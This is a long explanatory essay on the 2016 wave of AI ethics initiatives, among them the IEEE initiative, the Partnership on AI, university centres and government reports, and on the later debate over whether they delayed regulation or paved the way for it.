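# What the AI ethics initiatives of 2016 produced

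## What was launched in 2016, by whom and with what promises

The AI ethics initiatives of 2016 were a group of committees, research centres, funds and official reports about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. An engineering association started one of them and five large technology companies started another. Universities opened research centres, and public bodies in the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union published reports or draft principles. These initiatives, called "the 2016 wave" here for convenience, appeared between late 2015 and early 2017. A decade on, some people argue that the wave helped companies put off regulation, while others argue that it prepared the ground for the rules that came later. Both arguments are about consequences, so it helps to know first what the founders promised.

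### Why so much began at once

Work on the ethics of AI and robotics began before the 2016 wave. In a blog post titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, after the engineers' document it discusses, the roboticist Winfield (2016) names two forerunners in robot ethics: a 2006 "roboethics roadmap" from the European robotics network EURON, and a short set of principles of robotics from two British research councils. Work on algorithmic fairness was also under way. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues expressed mathematically the idea that a program that sorts people, for instance into good and bad credit risks, should treat similar people similarly. Two White House reports on big data in 2014 covered justice and accountability in automated decisions. The main American document of the 2016 wave, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016),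 cites both reports.

The technology had recently started to work. Deep learning is a method in which software with many layers of simple connected units learns patterns from examples. It improved quickly after about 2010, as data and computing power grew. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the best error rate on a well-known test in which programs label photographs fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. People get about 5 percent wrong. Investment followed, and Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, put equity funding of AI start-ups at more than $1 billion in a single quarter of 2016, a record.

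In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The line reappears in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial, and thousands of people signed it.

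In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In May the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. Its reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, rejected the finding and argued that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. The two sides were using different measures of fairness, and mathematicians soon proved that an imperfect score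 cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Much of the 2016 wave was already in preparation before AlphaGo and "Machine Bias". The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the Cambridge centre in December 2015. Newman, in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, dates the engineers' first informal discussions to late 2015. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reports that researchers at the five companies had been talking for about a year before they went public. The two spring events more plausibly gave these plans an audience than prompted them. The British parliamentary inquiry did open in March 2016, but because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when the House of Commons Science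 and Technology Committee asked for one.

### The engineers and the companies

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with more than 400,000 members that also writes technical standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. On 5 April 2016 its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, announced a Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems and invited anyone interested to join. Committees would propose standards projects and draft language for codes of conduct. In December the initiative published the first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which had more than a hundred contributors, and asked the public for comments. By then the Standards Association had approved three standards projects, on a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, the transparency of autonomous systems,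 and data privacy.

The draft and the three projects are different kinds of document. *Ethically Aligned Design* opens with principles, which are short statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, with no test of compliance. A technical standard is adopted by a standards body under formal rules and contains requirements that a product or process can be checked against. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe and ProPublica could both have signed a principle of fairness and still disagreed. The writers of a standard would have had to choose a measure of fairness, or at least set out how a developer should choose one.

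On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft formed a non-profit, the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, now usually called the Partnership on AI. In a joint statement, carried in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the founders promised to fund the organisation, conduct research, publish it under an open licence and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability. The partnership was a multi-stakeholder body, meaning that it brought together companies, academics and civil society groups, and its corporate and non-corporate members would have equal representation on the board. The founders also said that it did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies".

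In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote of building "new models of open collaboration and accountability" but gave no more detail. The joint statement set out no procedure for dealing with a member that ignored a recommendation. Parloff thought at the time that the companies were trying, at least in part, to defuse public worry about AI. Critics who suspected such motives later used the term "ethics washing" for talking about ethics to improve a reputation or delay regulation without changing conduct. A launch statement is not enough to judge whether the term fits. The equal board seats were a real concession on paper, but their value depended on what the outside members could get the companies to do.

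### The universities

The White House and New York University's Information Law Institute jointly ran the first AI Now symposium in New York on 7 July. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded a research group at Google, chaired it. According to the AI Now Institute, which grew out of the event, about a hundred experts spent the day in a closed workshop and then joined a public evening session. They discussed inequality, labour, health and ethics, looking five to ten years ahead. In NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016), Crawford asks who benefits, who faces the risks and "who gets to decide how these systems work".

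Russell, who led Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, wanted to study value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want when nobody can write that down completely. Open Philanthropy, which funded the centre, estimated in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) a 50 percent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Few founders of the 2016 initiatives stated in advance what would count as success, let alone how likely it was.

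The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge in October, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners. The University of Cambridge (2016) promised projects on autonomous weapons, transparent algorithms and AI's implications for democracy. Carnegie Mellon's programme, funded by a gift from the law firm K&L Gates, was narrower, and its promises were easier to check. Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016) lists two professorships, three doctoral fellowships and a conference every two years. In *New Research Center to Explore Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Markoff (2016) described the gift as one of an array of new efforts and quoted the university's president, Subra Suresh, who thought the technology was "far ahead of society's ability to restrain it".

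In 2016, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first in a series of reports, with a new expert panel due every five years for at least a century. The seventeen panel members looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city, from transport to policing. They asked governments to acquire technical expertise and to fund more research on fairness, security and privacy. The founders of the 2016 initiatives did not agree on what the problem was. The Stanford panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", while Hawking, speaking at the Cambridge launch a month later, expected powerful AI to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

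The last of the group, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, launched in January 2017 with the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as its first academic hosts. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), its backers wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and faith leaders to have a say in AI's development alongside engineers. They planned fellowships and research grants.

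### The governments

The American government held five public workshops, received 161 responses to a request for comments, and published its main report on 12 October. Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, count 23 recommendations in it. The National Science and Technology Council was cautious about regulation. It said officials should first ask whether existing rules already covered a risk, and should look for ways to lower the cost of compliance where new rules might slow useful inventions. It also wrote that training practitioners in ethics was necessary but would not be enough without technical tools for putting good intentions into practice. The government released a research plan alongside the report. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed in December, with three strategies: invest in AI, train people for new jobs, and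 help workers through the change.

The British committee published its report on the same October day and called for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles, advise the government and encourage public debate. Japan's communications ministry had already proposed eight draft principles for AI research and development at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016. They included transparency, controllability and accountability.

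Most of the 2016 initiatives were soft law or proposals for it, meaning guidance, codes and standards that set expectations but that no court or regulator enforces directly. The European Parliament, however, wanted binding rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. Its legal affairs committee published a draft report on robotics in May 2016, and in February 2017 the full Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose such rules. The resolution was not itself binding, since normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

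| Initiative | Launch | Sponsor | Money announced | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Announced December 2015; opened 19 October 2016 | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million | A research community across disciplines that works with industry and policymakers |
| IEEE Global Initiative | 5 April 2016 | IEEE Standards Association | – | Proposals for standards; language for codes of conduct |
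| Japanese draft principles | April 2016 | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | – | Eight principles for the G7 to discuss |
| European Parliament report on robotics | Draft May 2016; resolution February 2017 | Legal affairs committee | – | A request for binding liability rules and a code for engineers |
| AI Now symposium | 7 July 2016 | White House; New York University | – | Public debate on AI's near-term social effects |
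| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 29 August 2016 | Open Philanthropy; Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Research on value alignment; a larger AI safety field |
| Stanford AI100 report | September 2016; study began in 2014 | Stanford endowment | – | A new expert panel every five years |
| Partnership on AI | 28 September 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google/DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft | Founders to contribute; no sum given | Open research, best practices, equal board seats, no lobbying |
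| White House reports | 12 October and 20 December 2016 | US government | – | Recommendations on research, regulation, fairness and jobs |
| House of Commons report | 12 October 2016 | Science and Technology Committee | – | A request for a standing AI commission |
| K&L Gates endowment | 2 November 2016 | K&L Gates; Carnegie Mellon | $10 million | Professorships, fellowships, a conference every two years |
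| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | 10 January 2017 | Reid Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight Foundation and others | $27 million | Research and fellowships that bring other disciplines into AI |

The four sums for university work add up to roughly $43 million plus £10 million, mostly to be spent over several years. That is a small fraction of what investors put into AI start-ups in one quarter of 2016. There were also fewer separate efforts than the twelve rows suggest, because some shared people or funders. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft sat on the committee that oversaw the Stanford study and was a founder of the Partnership on AI. Russell, who led the Berkeley centre, also received about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, which funded the Cambridge centre.

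### Four tests

These promises differ so much that they are hard to compare. It helps to ask the same four questions about each initiative. Did it publish something specific (output)? Did outsiders adopt what it published (use)? Did a decision or a product change as a result (effect)? Is the effort still running in 2026 (persistence)?

If a committee publishes a code of conduct that no company adopts, the code counts as output but not as use. Adopting the code and training staff in it counts as use, but the code has no effect if the company ships the same product it would have shipped anyway.

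Effect is by far the hardest to establish. Companies drop products because of lawsuits, costs and bad press, and they have an obvious reason to credit their ethical principles afterwards. Better evidence would be a record of the decision itself, with some sign of what the company would otherwise have done. Persistence is easier to check. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies* page lists an event for 5 November 2026, almost exactly ten years after the gift. But persistence is easy to overrate, because an endowment can keep a programme going for decades whether or not anybody outside the university uses its work.

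## The case that the initiatives helped companies avoid regulation

Critics of the 2016 initiatives think the committees, funds and principles did harm by giving lawmakers a reason to wait, so that laws to restrain the companies came late, were weak or never passed. Two of the main critics had worked inside the projects they attacked, which makes them good witnesses to what people said there, but their experience is less useful for working out what legislatures would otherwise have done.

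### Ethics in place of law

Wagner (2018) made an early version of this argument in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. He argued that policymakers agreed they had to do something about technology but not on what, and that ethics was the easy choice. He wrote that it had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. A DeepMind project had used the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government.

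Wagner also criticized the European Commission, which planned in 2018 to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for applying it to digital technology. People can go to court to enforce a right, but not a guideline that a company ignores. He feared that the Commission would make guidelines binding only after companies had broken them often and publicly.

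He wanted to keep ethics but set six conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously: outside participation, independent oversight, openness about how decisions are made, reasons for the values chosen, no use of ethics to replace rights, and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law. At its launch, the Partnership on AI had equal board seats but no independent oversight, so it would have met only some of these conditions.

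The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's guidelines, published in April 2019. He wanted them to include "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would ban, but the group dropped these. In extracts from his newspaper article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he says he is "not proud" of the resulting compromise, but also calls it the best text in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, was also disappointed. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text.

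According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Metzinger argued that companies keep the ethical debate going so that they can trade for longer before a law disrupts their business. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he urged universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry".

This is first-hand evidence that the group weakened its guidelines, though industry was not the only cause. AlgorithmWatch reports that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw unless the group removed warnings about long-term risks. Floridi had recently agreed to join Google's short-lived ethics council. The same evidence gives less support to the claim that the guidelines delayed a law. The EU adopted its binding AI Act in 2024, and nobody can say whether it would have acted sooner without the guidelines.

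### Ochigame's three options

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for fourteen months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, led the group and helped direct the Harvard and MIT ethics fund's money. Ochigame left in August 2019, after Ito acknowledged taking money from Jeffrey Epstein. That December, Ochigame published the fullest version of the critics' case, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), in The Intercept.

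Ochigame describes three options governments have for any technology. They can pass no law and leave companies to their own principles, pass a moderate law that requires technical adjustments without much effect on profits, or tightly restrict or even ban the technology. Companies tend to accept the first two and oppose the third. Ochigame argues that "ethical AI" supports this position because it moves the discussion from whether anyone should use a system to how to make the system fairer.

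A police force that buys a facial recognition system with equal error rates for black and white faces has met a demand for fairness while still using the technology. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned facial recognition, while Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Ochigame thought some large companies might prefer mild rules to none because, unlike smaller rivals, they can afford specialist staff to comply.

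The evidence on the companies' motives is mixed. Cynthia Dwork, whose 2012 paper did much to start research on algorithmic fairness, told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. She added that Microsoft managers encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising system without regulatory problems. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, the Partnership's founding co-chair, met Ito's group in January 2019. According to Ochigame, he and Ito discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", but both said that they had started with better intentions. Those intentions would not refute the argument, because Suleyman could have been sincere in 2016 and still have helped to build something that companies later found convenient.

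A bigger difficulty is that little evidence could count against Ochigame's scheme. It fits a country with no AI law as well as a country with a moderate one. Only an initiative that told governments not to use a technology at all would count against it. The Partnership on AI came close to doing so in the episode that Ochigame uses as the main example.

### The California bail law

In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10, a law to end cash bail. Courts would instead use risk assessment tools to help decide whom to hold before trial. These tools, which are similar to COMPAS, score the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The law required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to address bias in the tools.

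In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help write a joint statement to the council. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation," they wrote. Two years earlier, the founders had said that they did not intend the Partnership to lobby. Ochigame accepts that the statement may not have been lobbying in the legal sense, but it was an attempt to influence how a law would work.

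The Media Lab was a member, and in December Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools outright, while the Partnership's draft dealt with "minimum requirements for responsible deployment". One colleague complained that the draft would "validate the use of" the tools by treating their faults as a technical matter that better data could solve. Another wrote that MIT, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the other non-profits had no power in the Partnership, and that their membership mostly made it look legitimate.

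The underlying problem was the data. The tools learn from records of arrests and convictions, which depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. A tool can therefore predict arrests quite well but still exaggerate the danger posed by people from heavily policed districts.

The group urged Ito to leave the Partnership and spend the money elsewhere. Ito partly agreed with them. He told David Siegel, a hedge fund chairman, that the people in the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that did not seem to work well. He kept the lab in anyway. (The human rights group Access Now did resign, in 2020.)

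The Partnership published its final text in April 2019, after its staff had added a sentence saying that many experts thought it could never be just to detain someone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame dismissed this as a "meek concession" that was easy to make because none of the big member companies sold pretrial tools.

But the published text goes much further than that sentence. Partnership on AI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019), tells policymakers either to avoid the tools in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways of meeting ten requirements. Ochigame does not mention this recommendation. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* adds that its staff and members know of no tool that would meet properly set standards on all ten. It asks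 legislatures to compare the tools with other possible reforms as well as with cash bail. It also reports many members' worry that officials would choose standards for "being easy to meet", which is close to what the Media Lab group had been saying. The news site InsideSources reported that Big Tech thought the algorithms were a bad idea.

Ochigame can reasonably reply that setting ten requirements implies a good enough tool would be acceptable, which is again the moderate option. The Partnership's members disagreed on this point, and the report leaves open whether any improvement could justify detaining someone based on a score without a hearing. Outsiders know the 2018 draft mainly through Ochigame's quotations, so it is hard to tell how much the objections strengthened it. If they strengthened it a lot, the episode also supports having critics inside such initiatives.

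The bail bonds industry paid for a referendum that put California's law on hold, and voters rejected the law in November 2020. The Partnership's report counts as output under the four tests, but there is no sign that it determined the result.

### The prison tool

A year after the bail report, the Partnership took a clearer position. On 26 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Attorney General William Barr told the federal prison service how to choose prisoners for transfer to home confinement. One factor was the prisoner's score on PATTERN, a tool for predicting whether someone will be rearrested after release. Anyone who scored above "minimum" risk would lose priority. An earlier version of PATTERN had rated 30 percent of white men as minimum risk but only 7 percent of African American men, according to Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*.

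*Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* (Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova, 2020), which the Partnership published on 30 April, opposed this use of the tool. The developers had not designed or tested PATTERN for early transfers, let alone in a pandemic. Its general score treated the risk of any new arrest, often for a minor offence, as a danger to the public. The score also took no account of illness, so a young diabetic with several petty convictions could score badly despite being at high risk from the virus.

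The paper is evidence against the strongest form of the critics' case, that the Partnership on AI only ever proposes adjustments, but it is weaker evidence than its title suggests. The Partnership said that PATTERN might be useful for its original purpose of guiding programmes for prisoners, and that the paper did not represent any particular member's views. PATTERN was also a government tool, so Ochigame's point about concessions that companies can easily make applies here too. All five founding companies operated in the facial recognition market, so a recommendation against police use of that technology would have been a much harder test.

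Civil rights groups raised this objection before the Partnership did, so officials would have heard it anyway. The groups told Barr in a letter of 3 April that his reliance on PATTERN was likely to perpetuate racial disparity (Upturn, 2020).

### The tobacco comparison

The other main criticism concerns money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as Americans began to connect smoking with lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. They also set up a research council. By 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money had gone to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. In 1990 jurors in a Mississippi liability trial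 saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

The Abdallas argued that the Partnership on AI played roughly the role for technology companies that the council had played for tobacco companies. They did not accuse the technology companies of a plot, and wrote that they could not prove intent. Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' internal papers, but nobody has a comparable archive for the technology companies. The Abdallas argued that money still skews research, because a professor who needs grants learns what a company's reviewers like and chooses questions to match, without anyone having to give an order.

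To find out how many professors had received company funding, they listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if the professor had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

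| Professors | Funding known | Had direct company money | Share of those known | Funding unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 | 77 | 52% | 118 |
| Working on AI | 83 | 48 | 58% | 52 |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 33 | 19 | 58% | 16 |

The 58 percent for AI ethics represents 19 people out of 33. Another 16 gave too little information to be classified. The share would be 39 percent if none of those 16 had taken company money and 71 percent if all of them had. The Abdallas also report 97 percent, but that figure includes anyone who had ever worked for one of the companies, even as an intern, or had a company scholarship as a student.

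Most importantly, the row for AI as a whole shows that professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had company money than AI professors in general. We would expect this if companies were simply paying for AI research and some of the recipients also wrote about ethics. It does not support the idea that companies singled out the ethicists. The Abdallas also acknowledge that all four departments are among the richest and best connected in the field.

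The figure shows that many of the people at these universities whom a government might ask for independent advice had a financial tie to the industry. Showing that the money influenced their work would require a study that compared what funded and unfunded researchers chose to study and concluded, or that followed the same researchers before and after a grant. Researchers studying the tobacco industry did some of this and found that industry-sponsored symposia were of poorer quality than others.

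Later work adds to the evidence of exposure but does not close that gap. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers and reports that company-funded work makes up a shrinking share of top AI conferences but has a growing influence on what other researchers cite. It does not measure policy positions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) deals more directly with politics. It criticises a 2024 article on how governments should use evidence about AI. Five of that article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that they did not disclose in it.

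### What would have happened otherwise

The critics' claim about regulation holds only if the initiatives prevented or weakened some law. American officials were already reluctant to regulate when the initiatives began. The National Science and Technology Council's cautious report came out two weeks after the Partnership's launch, so the Partnership can hardly have caused that reluctance. The four city bans on facial recognition, which Ochigame cites as the kind of law companies feared, passed when the initiatives were at their most visible.

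Companies also had more direct ways to influence lawmakers, which did not depend on the Partnership. Industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count cited in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, none of them with people then employed by companies developing general-purpose AI. They defined regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. Experts in 15 interviews described agenda-setting, in which companies influence what officials treat as the problem and which solutions seem normal. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and companies' influence on academics in 10. Some experts thought voluntary commitments set the agenda for later regulation, which is close to Ochigame's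 argument. One said companies can also influence academia more subtly, by backing researchers who already agree with them.

Most interviewees feared that rules would be weak or absent, but most did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. These opinions come from a small sample and were gathered before there was much law to judge. They suggest that the critics identified a real mechanism but overstated its effect.

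Binding law does not guarantee protection either. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, warns that hasty regulation can itself lead to capture, because legislators will then turn to the dominant companies for expertise. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, also objected that critics of company ethics had begun to trivialise moral philosophy itself. The bail episode supports her to some extent, because the researchers who objected to the Partnership's draft were making an ethical argument, and they worked in one of the ethics groups that Ochigame criticises.

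In the newest test, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the evidence that each comment cited. If companies were influencing officials by overwhelming them with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. But the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also described private meetings and dinners, which leave no public record to count.

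## The case that voluntary initiatives led to later rules

Supporters of the 2016 initiatives think that lawmakers could not have written good rules for AI that year, and that voluntary work gave lawmakers a vocabulary, draft requirements and experienced people to draw on later. They see this soft law as an early stage of regulation, while critics describe it as a replacement for regulation.

### From shared words to statutes

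Winfield and Jirotka (2018) argued in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* that ethical principles lead to standards, "which in turn lead to regulation", though they accepted that this simplified the process. Alan Winfield co-chaired the IEEE initiative's committee on general principles.

The first step toward rules is to clarify what terms mean. A passenger in a driverless car and someone investigating its crash both want "transparency", but the passenger needs a plain explanation and the investigator needs a record of what the sensors and software were doing. Once people have separated these meanings, they can agree on a principle, and a standards body can turn it into requirements that can be checked. The IEEE's transparency project, for example, set out to define measurable levels of transparency for each group.

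Governments can then enforce the standard in two ways. A regulator can refuse to license uncertified products. A public body can refuse to buy products that do not comply, which spreads the standard through a whole supply chain without a new statute.

The second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2017, listed the emergence of matching national and global policies among its aims, according to the law professor Gary Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In 2016 Winfield was pleased that diplomats and people from the United Nations and the US State Department had joined the work, because he thought it would need "influential advocates" to make a difference.

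In an interview with Desmond for *IEEE Initiative on Ethical Design Is Making Headway*, John Havens, the initiative's executive director, pointed to two early results: IBM had referred to the IEEE's work in its ethics guide for developers, and *Ethically Aligned Design* had led to 13 working groups on standards. One IEEE standard, IEEE 7000, covers ethical concerns during design. Sarah Spiekermann, who helped start and lead the group behind it, told Tagesspiegel (2021) that she expected it to become a flagship like ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards.

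Spiekermann's own account of how the group worked does not quite fit the sequence, though. In Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), she writes that the group started from her textbook and chose not to adopt a ready-made list of principles. The standard instead tells an organisation how to identify the values of the people affected by a product. It seems to have developed more alongside *Ethically Aligned Design* than from it.

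In August 2021, the Partnership on AI also answered a request for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, which was preparing a framework for managing AI risks. The Partnership offered its own projects as examples, including a public database of AI failures.

In *Ethics is the new quality*, Winfield compares company ethics to quality control in manufacturing. Competition forced manufacturers to improve quality in the 1970s, but he thinks the biggest AI companies face no such pressure over ethics, "which is why regulation is both necessary and inevitable". He was less sure what the regulation would be. A set of his slides hosted by the University of York lists named documents under ethics and standards, but under regulation it lists only driverless cars, assistive robotics and drones, each with a question mark.

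### Why law could not come first

Marchant gives several reasons why ordinary regulation was a poor fit for AI. The technology cuts across industries and government agencies, and no existing regulator was responsible for some of its risks, such as biased algorithms and job losses. Nobody knew which risks would matter most. Governments also feared falling behind other countries. Above all, the technology changed faster than agencies could write rules, a mismatch legal scholars call the pacing problem. Wallach and Marchant warn that hurried rules will probably be obsolete "by the time the ink dries".

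Marchant called soft law a second-best solution and conceded much of the critics' case, including that only responsible companies comply, that the wording is often too vague to check, and that some organisations use it for "whitewashing". But he argued that soft law can gradually "harden" into regulation, and that other institutions can enforce it in the meantime. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it. In an injury case, a court can treat a company's failure to follow an IEEE standard as evidence of carelessness.

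In April 2018 a House of Lords committee decided that general AI legislation would be inappropriate "at this stage" and recommended a voluntary code that could later "provide the basis for statutory regulation". This supports the idea that voluntary work was meant to come before law, but a critic could also cite it as an example of ethics initiatives giving legislators a reason to wait.

The claim that law could not come first is also too strong. The European Parliament asked for binding rules on robots in February 2017, and the European Commission chose in 2018 not to propose any yet, although the pacing problem was a decent reason to wait.

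Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that researchers at Arizona State University, where Marchant works, found 634 soft law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019. About 90 percent dated from 2017 to 2019. Only about 30 percent publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation, so most gave later regulators little to copy beyond their wording.

Not all supporters of soft law expect it to become binding. Thierer (2022) embraces it because he thinks the traditional way of governing new technology has become "difficult and, frankly, unlikely" to work. His position is close to what the critics feared. The earlier case of nanotechnology gives mixed support to the claim that voluntary initiatives lead to later rules. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, report that an international committee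 founded in 2005 had published 95 nanotechnology standards by November 2021, and that such standards influenced national policy. They also found that little binding international law had followed, despite calls for a treaty. In *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023), Marchant still described most AI governance as soft law.

### Ethics bashing, and three waves

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, offered a different defence. She agreed that companies engaged in ethics washing but thought that many critics had slipped into "ethics bashing", treating ethics as if it were the same thing as ethics boards and self-regulation. She argued that they did this because they mistook moral philosophy for a form of public relations, a rival to political organising, or an academic pastime with no bearing on practical problems. She saw it as a way of judging between policies, including self-regulation. Someone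 who argues that a company should not police itself because the people it harms have no say, for example, is doing moral philosophy.

Bietti's reply works as a defence of ethics, but it does little to defend the institutions. She does not claim that voluntary schemes lead to law, so a reader can accept her whole argument and still think that the Partnership on AI achieved nothing.

In VentureBeat's *The term ethical AI is finally starting to mean something* (2020), Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, divided AI ethics into three waves. Philosophers dominated the first, which produced 74 sets of principles or guidelines between 2016 and 2019. Computer scientists led the second and looked for technical fixes to bias. The third, which she welcomed, focused on power and justice, including whether anyone should use a given system at all. She thought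 the first wave's neglect of law had exposed it to charges of ethics washing.

Kind revised this account four months later, after Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team who had warned about the risks of large language models. In *How to create space for ethics in AI* (VentureBeat, 2020), Kind wrote that she had seen only "co-option" in the work of researchers inside companies and had missed how much they resisted their employers. She now described ethical AI as a placeholder for regulation or a complement to it, and expected regulation and competition reform to be the most important tools in 2021.

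Kind's waves usefully describe what people argued about, but they do not show that one wave caused the next. Her examples of progress in 2020 are also a problem for the soft-law argument. A Dutch court stopped a system for detecting welfare fraud, and the English Court of Appeal ruled against a police force's use of facial recognition. The judges relied on existing law, including the right to privacy, and did not need an AI statute or agreed AI principles.

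### People who moved

Terah Lyons advised the US government's chief technology officer on AI policy before becoming the Partnership on AI's founding executive director in October 2017. She directed its staff and research, and the Partnership published its 2019 bail report under her leadership, but she could not require member companies to follow its recommendations. Her move from government to the Partnership may have brought a public official's concerns into the organization, but it does not show that the Partnership's ideas reached the government.

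A better example came in November 2021, when FTC chair Lina Khan hired the AI Now researchers Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. They joined an AI strategy group in the FTC's Office of Policy Planning, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021). A former FTC lawyer quoted by Kelley Drye (2021) thought Whittaker's influence on policy and enforcement could become Khan's "privacy legacy".

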